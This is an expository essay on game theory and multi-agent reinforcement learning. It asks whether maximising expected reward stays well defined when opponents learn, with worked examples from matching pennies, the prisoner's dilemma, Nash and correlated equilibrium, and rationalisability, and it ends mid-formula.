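# Whether maximising expected reward is rational when several agents learn together

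## Expected payoff, games and Nash equilibrium

Economists and computer scientists commonly define a rational agent as one that maximises its expected reward. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, chooses the option it believes would give the best result on average. This definition works well for an agent that faces the weather or a slot machine. It is harder to apply when the reward also depends on the choices of other agents, who change their behaviour as they learn.

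Game theory is the study of choices that depend on one another. John von Neumann proved one of its basic theorems in 1928, for two players with opposed interests, and in 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the field's pioneering book. The mathematician John Nash added the field's central idea, the Nash equilibrium, in 1950. Models of players who learn followed almost immediately. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have extended reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to settings with several learners.

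Economists and designers of learning agents usually start from a definition of "rational" based on expected outcome, but the term has other uses. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the term and finds no unified definition. Some researchers mean correct reasoning, while others mean the best result an agent can reach with limited time and computing power.

### One agent on its own

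A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. Economists often call it utility, and reinforcement learning researchers usually call it reward. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A bet that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected payoff of 3.

The standard reason for caring about averages is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about agents that rank lotteries, meaning gambles with stated probabilities. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, always prefers a higher chance of the better prize, and meets a few similar conditions. Then one can assign a utility to every outcome so that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* that anyone who rejects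 this conclusion must also reject at least one of the conditions.

Utility in this sense is different from money. Most people would take a sure 999,999 dollars over an even chance of two million or nothing, although the gamble pays more on average. This is consistent with the theorem, because the second million is worth less to them than the first. The scale of utility is also arbitrary, since multiplying all of one agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of its choices. Comparing two players' payoffs therefore cannot show which of them gains more.

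The usual model for an agent that acts many times in a row is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17.

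If the numbers of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1, an optimal policy always exists. One way to see this is to compute it. Write V(s) for the most that the agent can expect to earn from state s onwards. These values have to satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(next state) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward. We can find V by starting with any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single set of values. A policy that takes the maximising action in every state is then optimal from every starting point and never needs to randomise. There may be several such policies, but they all earn the same expected payoff. "The optimal policy" is therefore a well-defined target for a lone agent to learn,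 provided that the rules that determine rewards and next states do not change.

### Two games

A game, in its simplest form, has a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each player chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. Two small games recur in the following sections.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The row player, the matcher, wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

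| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Whatever one player gains, the other loses, which makes this a zero-sum game. The prisoner's dilemma mixes common and opposed interests:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate rooms, each of whom can stay silent or confess. Shoham and Leyton-Brown prefer an example with two users of a computer network. Each user can cooperate by running software that slows down when the network is congested, or defect by running software that does not. If both cooperate, each has a delay of one millisecond, and if both defect, each has a delay of three. If only one defects, the defector has no delay and the cooperator has a delay of four milliseconds.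 A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma whenever a lone defector does better than two cooperators, who do better than two defectors, who do better than a lone cooperator.

A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is dominated, since defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In matching pennies, neither action is dominated, so the matcher needs a belief about what the opponent will do.

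Suppose the matcher believes the opponent will show heads with probability 0.7. Heads then has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and tails has an expected payoff of −0.4. Heads is the matcher's best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given a belief about how the others will play. For a general probability p, the expected payoff is 2p − 1 for heads and 1 − 2p for tails. The best response is therefore heads when p is above 0.5 and tails when it is below, so a very small change of belief around 0.5 can switch the matcher's choice from one to the other. At exactly 0.5, both actions have an expected payoff of zero, and so does any mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the two.

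The payoff table for matching pennies does not determine p, so it does not determine an optimal strategy either. Shoham and Leyton-Brown write that the notion of an optimal strategy "is not meaningful" in a game, because the best strategy depends on what the others choose. The notion becomes meaningful again once the others' behaviour is specified. For a game with many states, Murphy expresses the next-state probabilities one agent faces as an average over the other agents' possible actions, weighted by their policies. If those policies are held fixed, the agent is back in a Markov decision process and has an optimal policy.

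In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best against any opponent, but in the repeated game the best strategy depends on the opponent. The same players meet in every round, and a strategy can base each move on everything that has happened so far. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever against tit-for-tat earns 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. Defecting forever earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 29.3, which is still less than cooperating throughout. Against an opponent who always defects, the best reply is to defect from the start, for a total of 10, and cooperating in the first round loses a point. Because the two opponents call for different first moves,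 no strategy is best against both, and a player who does not know which one it faces cannot work out an optimal policy from the payoffs alone.

### Nash equilibrium

Game theorists consider all the players' strategies together. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, although both would earn more if both cooperated.

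Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which both players pick a definite side, because one of them would always do better by switching. It does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player shows heads with probability 0.5. Each player then has the same expected payoff from either side, so neither can gain by changing strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

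In the equilibrium of matching pennies, the matcher shows heads with probability 0.5, but against an opponent who mixes evenly it would do just as well showing heads every time. The matcher gains nothing directly from mixing evenly and does so only because the opponent could exploit any other mix. Theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy is. It may be a literal coin toss. Shoham and Leyton-Brown list other readings: the other players' uncertainty about a definite choice, how often a player takes each action over many rounds, or the share of a large population that takes it. The last two matter most for learning, because a player's average behaviour can settle at 0.5 while its actual choices follow a pattern.

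Playing the equilibrium does not always earn the most. In matching pennies, mixing evenly guarantees an average of zero against any opponent, but always choosing heads earns an average of 0.4 against someone who shows heads 70 per cent of the time. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors tournaments, which they write are never won by equilibrium players; the champion of a 495-person contest in Toronto in 2005 said that he read his opponents' minds. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, reply that somebody has to win any large tournament, and the winner's strategy may have done well only because of the opponents it happened to meet. They ask instead whether the population as a whole resembles an equilibrium, so that no strategy could expect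 to beat the field. They are right that the tournament is weak evidence against equilibrium as a description of a population, but a single player with a well-founded belief about a predictable opponent can still earn more by departing from equilibrium.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that rational agents play Nash equilibria may be making any of three claims. The first is that a rational agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. The second is that rational players who hold rational beliefs about one another will play an equilibrium. The third is that agents who adapt to experience will eventually reach an equilibrium, even if they start far from it.

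The claim that a rational choice maximises expected payoff needs no special theory of games. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), holds that the acts of other agents are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". An agent forms degrees of belief about them and maximises as usual. Shoham and colleagues, however, remark in a footnote that the axiomatic case for expected utility does not extend naturally to several agents. They have a point, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with stated probabilities, whereas a player facing an opponent has to supply its own, and the rule of maximising expected payoff does not determine what they should be.

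Players can each maximise expected payoff given their beliefs and still not reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Bob, approach each other on a road in a country without traffic rules. Each earns 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise, so both of these outcomes are equilibria. If Ann is sure Bob will keep right and Bob is sure Ann will keep left, then Ann keeps right, Bob keeps left, and they crash. Each has chosen the best response to a belief that the other could reasonably have made true, but the result is not an equilibrium because the beliefs were wrong. Rationality alone does not provide correct beliefs about what others will choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common knowledge that everyone is rational is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium play. Fudenberg and Levine add that Nash himself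 saw the need for some way to coordinate the players' expectations. The problem does not arise in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player's best response is the same under any belief about an independent opponent.

Learning sometimes fills the gap, because a driver who has crashed a few times will revise her beliefs, but it does not always lead to an equilibrium. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player assumes that the opponent draws its actions from a fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from past frequencies, and plays a best response to the estimate. The frequencies of play converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum games but, as Shoham and colleagues note, not in games generally. Murphy reports that players who instead adjust their mixed strategies in small steps that raise their expected payoff may also fail to settle, even with two players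 and two actions each. For Fudenberg and Levine, the main task of the economic theory of learning is to find out under what conditions play comes to resemble an equilibrium.

The claim about choice can be true even when the other two are false. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a perfectly rational Bayesian would use fictitious play if she were convinced that her opponent's actions came from a fixed but unknown distribution, and if her initial beliefs had a suitable mathematical form. Two such players may never reach an equilibrium, even though each maximises her expected payoff in every round, given her beliefs. Their mistake is to believe that the other player's actions come from a fixed distribution, when the other player is also learning.

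## Treating other learning agents as part of the environment

Someone who defines rationality as maximising expected reward can accept that opponents learn and still see no reason to change the definition. A farmer in a changing climate needs better forecasts but doesn't need a new definition of rationality. Similarly, Stalnaker holds that games require no special theory of rational choice, and many reinforcement learning researchers treat other agents as part of the environment.

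### The case for reward alone

Reinforcement learning researchers often start from the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that rewards can represent any goal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose the stronger hypothesis that an agent that maximises reward in a rich environment will acquire perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence, because it needs them to earn the reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to find nuts, remember where it hid them, and bluff about the location so that other animals do not steal them.

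Silver and colleagues define the agent as whatever makes the decisions, and the environment as everything else, including the agent's own body and all other agents. The environment's response can depend on everything that has happened so far, so their model can include opponents who adapt. They compare such an opponent to a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt.

Game theorists often describe social intelligence as equilibrium play. Silver and colleagues prefer reward maximisation, partly because a maximiser can take advantage of other agents' mistakes instead of assuming that they make none. They add that a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, whereas a reward-maximisation problem has only one optimal value. They grant that equilibrium strategies are robust, and that in a two-player zero-sum game they secure the best possible result against the worst possible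 opponent. But they expect a maximiser to be cautious too when caution increases its expected reward. An agent that cannot tell which strategies it will meet should hedge, and an agent that faces other learners may have to randomise so that they cannot exploit it.

The point about mistakes is sound, as the matcher who earns 0.4 against a predictable opponent shows. The point about uniqueness is weaker, because the optimal value is unique only for a given environment, and the environment includes the other agents' behaviour. In the earlier driving example, Ann has a best choice for each side Bob might keep to, but she does not know which side he will choose, and Bob has the same problem with her.

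### Opponents who do not learn

An agent whose opponents have fixed policies is back in a Markov decision process, so it can treat them as part of the environment without any error. Write π(b | s) for the probability that the others take the combination of actions b in state s. The agent's own rewards and next-state probabilities are averages weighted by π:

R̄(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × R(s, a, b)

P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

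In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) states that the optimal policy of this process is exactly a best response to the others' policies. For example, matching pennies has only one state, and against an opponent who shows heads with probability 0.7, it becomes a two-armed bandit with expected rewards of 0.4 and −0.4.

The method also works for some opponents who react. Against tit-for-tat, the only thing a player needs to keep track of is its own last move, which tit-for-tat will copy. That gives a decision process with two states. Garrido-Merchán solves it for the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here with a discount factor of 0.6. The best policy is to defect when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and to cooperate when it is about to defect. This alternation earns 7.81, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating and 6.5 for always defecting. (With the discount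 factor of 0.9 used earlier, always cooperating is best.)

An agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process if the opponent's rule for reacting stays the same and the agent can observe whatever the opponent's next move depends on. If the opponent has a hidden memory, the process is only partially observable, and the agent has to infer part of the state from what it sees. This is harder to solve, but it is still a single-agent problem.

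### Opponents who learn

Suppose that two people play matching pennies in blocks of 100 rounds. The matcher chooses one side for each block. The opponent starts by showing heads with probability 0.7 and lowers this by 0.1 after every block in which the matcher showed heads. Here is what happens, on average, to a matcher who shows heads throughout:

| Block | Opponent's probability of heads | Payoff per round | Average payoff so far |
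|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |

Heads is the best response at the start, but by the eighth block it loses every round. A matcher who compares the average past payoffs of heads and tails will notice the change only after a delay. Tails is better from block 4 onwards, yet the average payoff for heads stays positive until the end of block 5. The matcher loses 60 points over blocks 4 and 5, whereas switching to tails at the start of block 4 would have gained 40.

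A shorter memory helps a little, since a matcher who looks only at the latest block switches two blocks sooner. However, an average over 100 rounds already has a typical random error of about 0.1, and over 10 rounds the error is about 0.3, which could easily hide the change the matcher is looking for.

The same problem removes the usual guarantees for reinforcement learning. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state:

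Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

For a lone agent in a finite, stationary environment, these estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate. The shrinking steps let random errors average out. When an opponent learns, π(b | s) changes over time, and so do the averages R̄ and P̄. The correct values then change while the agent is estimating them, and the shrinking steps make the agent adjust to those changes more and more slowly.

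*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that an agent's expected return can change because others update their policies, even if its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes the result as a loss of the Markov property, because the next state and reward depend on how far the other agents have got in their learning as well as on the present state and action. The paper distinguishes this from an environment that changes by itself, and this difference limits the comparison with the farmer. The climate does not respond to one farmer's choice of crop, but the opponent in matching pennies shows fewer heads because the matcher keeps choosing heads.

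Learners can mislead one another even when they want the same thing. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents share a single payoff and each has three actions:

| Shared payoff | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Action 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Early in training, each agent tries its actions at random. Against a random partner, action 0 earns −3.33 on average, action 1 earns −4.67 and action 2 earns 1.33. Both agents therefore learn to choose action 2 and earn 4, although they could have earned 10. Each agent's estimates were accurate while its partner acted at random, but the partner stopped doing so as it learned.

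In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue that such failures arise because model-free learning is backward-looking: it learns from rewards without a model that predicts what will happen next. They compare it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which amounts to doing more of what worked in the past. This is a good rule if the future resembles the past, but they argue that agents among other learners should update their policies based on a predicted future. They make the same criticism of the usual way of training language-model agents, in which developers first train a model to predict text and then use it only as the starting point for model-free learning.

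Developers still train agents separately, with each treating the others as part of its environment. One reason is the number of values that a joint method may have to store. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a method that keeps a value for every combination of actions needs m^N values per state for N agents with m actions each, which is nearly ten million for ten agents with five actions each. It also reports that independent learners have done well in some cooperative and competitive tasks, especially with techniques that stabilise training. One such technique gives each agent a "fingerprint", an extra input that indicates roughly what stage the others' training has reached. These successes on particular tasks do not guarantee that independent learning will work in general.

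Silver and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. Their hypothesis concerns the goal of maximising reward and leaves open how an agent should pursue it. They offer no guarantee about how quickly an agent will learn, and they acknowledge that learning will fail in some artificially constructed environments. The failure of Q-learning's guarantee counts against one method of maximising reward, but does not show that reward is the wrong thing to maximise.

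### Adding the learning process to the state

A defender of reward maximisation can go further and include the opponents' learning in the description of the environment. In the matching pennies example, suppose the opponent also raises its probability of heads by 0.1 after each block in which the matcher showed tails. A matcher who knows this can treat the opponent's current probability of heads, p, as the state. Since p has eleven possible values, from 0 to 1, and the rules for moving between them never change, the problem is again a Markov decision process.

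When p is 0.5, a block of heads earns nothing and lowers p to 0.4. A block of tails then earns 0.2 per round and brings p back to 0.5. By alternating these blocks, the matcher earns an average of 0.1 per round, more than the equilibrium payoff of zero. No plan earns more in the long run, because p cannot rise or fall for ever, and each fall and the rise that reverses it average 0.1 per round. The matcher is choosing its actions partly for their effect on what the opponent learns, an approach researchers call opponent shaping.

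This reply preserves the definition, because maximising expected reward against opponents is a well-defined problem whenever they follow a fixed learning rule, however complicated. But the agent has to know the rule. Alternating sides is the best plan against this particular opponent, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would win every round.

An agent that does not know the rule could treat the whole history of play as the state, as the model in *Reward is enough* allows. But matching pennies has four possible outcomes per round, so ten rounds have 1,048,576 possible histories. The history also grows every round, so the agent never returns to the same state and cannot learn by trying different actions there. It has to assume that some histories are alike, and any such assumption is in effect a partial model of the opponent.

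Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, rank algorithms for dealing with other agents by sophistication. The simplest treat change as random fluctuation, and slightly more sophisticated ones forget old data. Others prepare for particular types of opponent or learn a model of the opponent from its behaviour. The most sophisticated assume that the opponent may be modelling them too. Garrido-Merchán writes that modelling opponents as simple machines with a finite memory degrades gracefully if the true opponent is somewhat outside the agent's list of possible machines, but "catastrophically" if the opponent is learning.

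Modelling the opponent is harder when the opponent is also modelling the matcher. A matcher who predicts how the opponent learns then has to predict how the opponent predicts the matcher, and so on without end. Meulemans and colleagues regard consistent mutual prediction as a central problem for forward-looking learners. Their own agents solve it only if their initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability to how the world, including the other agents, actually works. An agent that includes its opponent's learning in the state has a well-defined problem for each opponent, but the payoffs still do not determine which opponent to expect.

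### Small influence in large populations

In a large population, an agent may not need a model of each opponent. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, observe that one commuter's choice of route has almost no effect on the traffic. They compare such people to price takers, buyers and sellers who treat the market price as fixed because none of them can move it alone. People in this position may learn much as "foresight-free" models predict. In these models, agents choose actions according to past payoffs and ignore how their choices might change what others do later.

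Their main illustration is an experiment by H. Danieli on a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gained 1 if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 10 and the cooperator lost 10. Participants played 300 rounds in groups of four. When each person kept the same partner, 65 per cent of choices in the last 50 rounds were cooperative. When Danieli shuffled the partners after every round, the figure was 15 per cent. Models that leave out foresight predict that cooperation will decline with experience, so they fail for fixed pairs, whose members can reward and punish each other, but do much better for the shuffled groups.

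Erev and Roth do not claim that simple models fit every large game. They point out that how players are matched matters as well as how many there are. Even in a large population, people who meet the same partner for a few rounds in a row can learn to cooperate.

They also report a test in which a simple learning model predicted how pairs of people would play ten randomly chosen constant-sum games, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The model's predictions were about as accurate as the average behaviour of 16 other pairs playing the same game, whereas the equilibrium predictions were only slightly more accurate than the behaviour of one other pair. The model gives a weight of 0.45 to the latest payoff, so after five more rounds a payoff has only about 5 per cent of its original influence. People in these experiments seem to forget quickly, which is sensible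 when opponents may change. However, Erev and Roth do not offer these findings about behaviour as a standard of rational choice.

In a theory of rational choice, an agent's environment cannot be treated as fixed just because the agent has little influence on it, since the other agents are also learning. A commuter can safely ignore her own effect on the traffic, but if thousands of drivers learn that one road was faster yesterday, they may all take it today and make it slower.

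Mathematicians study this with mean-field games, which replace a large number of similar agents with the distribution of their states. An agent that knows how this distribution will develop faces a single-agent decision problem whose rules change over time in a known way. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy that is optimal given the path the population takes when every agent follows that policy. According to Garrido-Merchán, if n interchangeable agents all use this policy and their rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the population, the most any of them could gain by deviating is of the order of 1/√n. Ignoring a constant factor that depends on the problem, this is 0.32 for ten agents, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.03 for a thousand. Most tests of multi-agent learning use between two and 25 agents, too few for this bound to be useful. Danieli's groups of four are also too small, so although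 people in them behaved much like learners without foresight, this does not show that it was safe to do so.

In a large enough population, an agent can forecast the population's overall behaviour instead of modelling every opponent, which is much less demanding, though the forecast still has to be right. One way to compute it is to find the best policy for an assumed path of the population, simulate everyone following that policy, and repeat with the new path. Garrido-Merchán reports that this procedure converges if agents prefer to avoid crowds and each update is suitably damped, but that it can cycle without such conditions.

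## Whether maximising expected payoff leads to equilibrium play

A player who knows that her opponents are rational can use this to predict what they will do, but game theorists disagree about how much she can predict. A thoughtful maximiser will always play a Nash equilibrium if this knowledge singles one out, but she needs another basis for her forecast if it only rules out a few foolish moves.

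### The exchange of 1982

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, adopted the subjective view of probability, which treats a probability as one person's degree of belief. On this view, a player can have degrees of belief about an opponent's move. If the game is played only once, her opinions about the opponent's goals, or about what the opponent expects of her, matter only because they help her predict that move. She should therefore make the best forecast she can from her evidence and choose a best response to it. She may reasonably doubt that the opponent is rational, since that is a question of fact. These premises don't ensure that the two players' forecasts are consistent with each other, so they don't guarantee an equilibrium.

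Kadane and Larkey concluded that some standard distinctions in game theory, such as the one between zero-sum and other games, matter less than they seem to. The difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more, presumably because repetition gives a player evidence about her opponent.

The economist John Harsanyi replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He described equilibrium and similar solution concepts as attempts to define rational action among players who all expect each other to act rationally. He argued that rejecting these concepts means ignoring the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational.

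A game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how useful this information can be. Ann chooses the row and Bob chooses the column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Suppose Ann thinks Bob will choose Right with probability 0.5 and each of his other actions with probability 0.25. Her best response is then Bottom, with an expected payoff of 2. But Left always earns Bob more than Right, which earns him nothing, so a rational Bob will never choose Right. If Ann knows this, Bottom is worthless to her and she should not choose it.

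Harsanyi is right that Ann should use what she knows about Bob, but Kadane and Larkey's rule allows her to. Stalnaker's approach to games explicitly allows this too. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that other agents' utilities matter to a player only as information, which she can combine with beliefs about their rationality to predict their actions. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Jacques Dreze take a similar view. *Rationality and Best Response* (Frahm 2015) quotes their 2009 remark that strategic games and games against nature "can – perhaps should – be treated similarly".

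How much a player can infer from her opponents' rationality remains in dispute. Once Ann and Bob have dropped Bottom and Right, they face a pure coordination game in which each earns 3 if they coordinate and 1 if they do not. Ann may choose Top because she expects Left, while Bob chooses Centre because he expects Middle. Like the two drivers who crashed, they fail to coordinate, even if each is certain that the other is rational.

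### Rationalisable strategies

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what players can infer from each other's rationality. Bernheim's paper, *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumes that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events. It also assumes common knowledge that all players are rational in the statistician Leonard Savage's sense, which means that they maximise expected payoff given their own subjective probabilities. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

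A strategy is rationalisable if it is a best response to some belief that is consistent with these premises. The belief may give positive probability only to opponents' strategies that are themselves best responses to some belief, which has to meet the same test in turn. In matching pennies, the matcher can justify showing heads as follows:

- She expects the opponent to show heads.
- He would show heads if he expected her to show tails.
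- He could expect tails from her if he thought that she expected tails from him.
- She could expect tails from him if she thought that he expected heads from her.
- He could expect heads from her if he thought that she expected heads from him, which is where the chain began.

The chain can repeat forever without anyone in it being irrational. It includes heads and tails for both players, so it justifies all four actions. Harsanyi's information therefore rules out no action in matching pennies.

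In a game with two players, the rationalisable strategies are the ones that survive repeated elimination of dominated strategies, as in the game between Ann and Bob. Each round requires another layer of knowledge. Ann can drop Bottom if she knows Bob's payoffs and that he is rational, but Bob can rely on her dropping it only if he knows that she knows this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that even small doubts may undermine the conclusion of a long chain of such reasoning. The same problem affects backward induction, which reasons from the last move of a game to the first.

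Every strategy in a Nash equilibrium is rationalisable, but some rationalisable strategies are not part of any Nash equilibrium. Bernheim gives an example in which each player would earn 3 in the only equilibrium. Each player also has two other rationalisable actions, and players who used only those would earn 3.5 on average if they were equally likely to outguess each other. He concludes that Nash play depends on what people expect, and that it may be plausible in one game and implausible in another. He writes that the question of whether a reader playing against him would expect him to follow the equilibrium is "one of psychology, not rationality".

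### What Nash equilibrium requires

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, set out what rational players have to know for an equilibrium to follow. In the simplest case, every player knows her own payoffs and what the others will do. Each rational player then chooses a best response to the others' actual choices, so the choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition. The players do not need to know that the others are rational. But players who choose at the same time do not usually know each other's choices.

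Aumann and Brandenburger's main results assume that players know each other's beliefs rather than each other's choices. They call a player's probabilities for the others' actions her conjecture, and they count a player as knowing something if she gives it probability 1. In their two-player theorem, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, even without common knowledge, if each player knows both payoff functions, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational.

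Matching pennies shows how the conditions work. Suppose the matcher believes her opponent will show heads with probability 0.7. If he knows this, and knows her payoffs and that she is rational, he is certain that she will show heads, so his only best response is tails. If she in turn knows his conjecture, his payoffs and that he is rational, she is certain that he will show tails, which contradicts her 0.7. Any probability other than 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction. In general, each player can give positive probability only to those of the other's actions that are best responses to the other's conjecture, as an equilibrium requires.

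With three or more players, all players must still know the payoffs and that everyone is rational, but the conjectures must be common knowledge and the players must have a common prior. A common prior means that the players' probabilities differ only because they have different information. Under these conditions, all the other players hold the same conjecture about what any given player will do, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

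An example from the same paper shows why the conditions are stricter. Two people play matching pennies, and a third can take a sure 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. In the game's only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the sure 2. But suppose he thinks the coins will match with probability 0.75, while also thinking each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Then the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. Aumann and Brandenburger show that he can hold this belief even if the players have a common prior, they all know each other's conjectures, and their rationality is common knowledge. He can also hold it if the conjectures are common knowledge but there is no common prior.

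Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a player could know an opponent's beliefs in the way that a woman buying a car might know the statistics on customers' bargaining from which the salesman forms his expectations of her, though they do not want to make too much of this example. Their conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, since players can also reach one by accident. Even so, their theorem for two players supports Kadane and Larkey more than Harsanyi. It assumes that each player knows the other's conjecture as well as the other's rationality, and being rational does not tell a player what the other's conjecture is.

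### No reason to mix

The matcher in matching pennies gains nothing by mixing when her opponent mixes evenly, and the same is true of players in every mixed equilibrium. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions, so it can be a best response only if those actions are equally good. Any other mixture of them is then also a best response.

The equilibrium probabilities can seem strange as advice, because raising a player's payoff for an action may not make her choose it more often. Suppose matching on heads now pays the matcher 3 instead of 1, while all the other payoffs stay the same. In the new equilibrium she still shows heads half of the time, because that keeps heads and tails equally good for her opponent. He lowers his probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, which keeps heads and tails equally good for her.

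A player who has decided to toss a coin has no reason to act on the result afterwards. Harsanyi proposed a way round this problem in 1973 by supposing that each player's payoffs vary slightly with a private mood. Each player then has a definite reason for her choice, but the others cannot see her mood, so they can only assign probabilities to what she will do. These probabilities approach those of the mixed equilibrium in almost all cases as the variations shrink.

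Aumann and Brandenburger treat a player's mixed strategy as the other players' beliefs about what that player will do. Players then don't have to randomise, but the equilibrium no longer specifies which action each should choose. Suppose that Ann and Bob each earn 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. In one equilibrium each expects the other to choose High with probability 1/3, so both actions have an expected payoff of 2/3. Ann may then choose High and Bob Low, in which case both earn nothing and their choices are not an equilibrium, even though their beliefs are.

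### Correlated equilibrium

The third player in the betting example thought that the two coins might be correlated. Aumann introduced an equilibrium concept in 1974 that allows for this. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), he illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which two players can each yield or dare:

| Chicken | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
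| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator draws one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3: both yield, only the row player dares, or only the column player dares. The mediator then privately tells each player her own part. A player told to dare knows that the other was told to yield, so daring earns her 7 and yielding would earn 6. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to dare. Yielding earns her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and daring would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Each player therefore does best to obey if she expects the other to obey.

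A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by departing from her recommended action. In a game with two players, write p(j, k) for the probability that the row player's recommendation is j and the column player's is k, and h(j, k) for the row player's payoff. The condition for the row player is that, for every recommended action j and every alternative q,

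Σ_k p(j, k) × [ h(j, k) − h(q, k) ] ≥ 0

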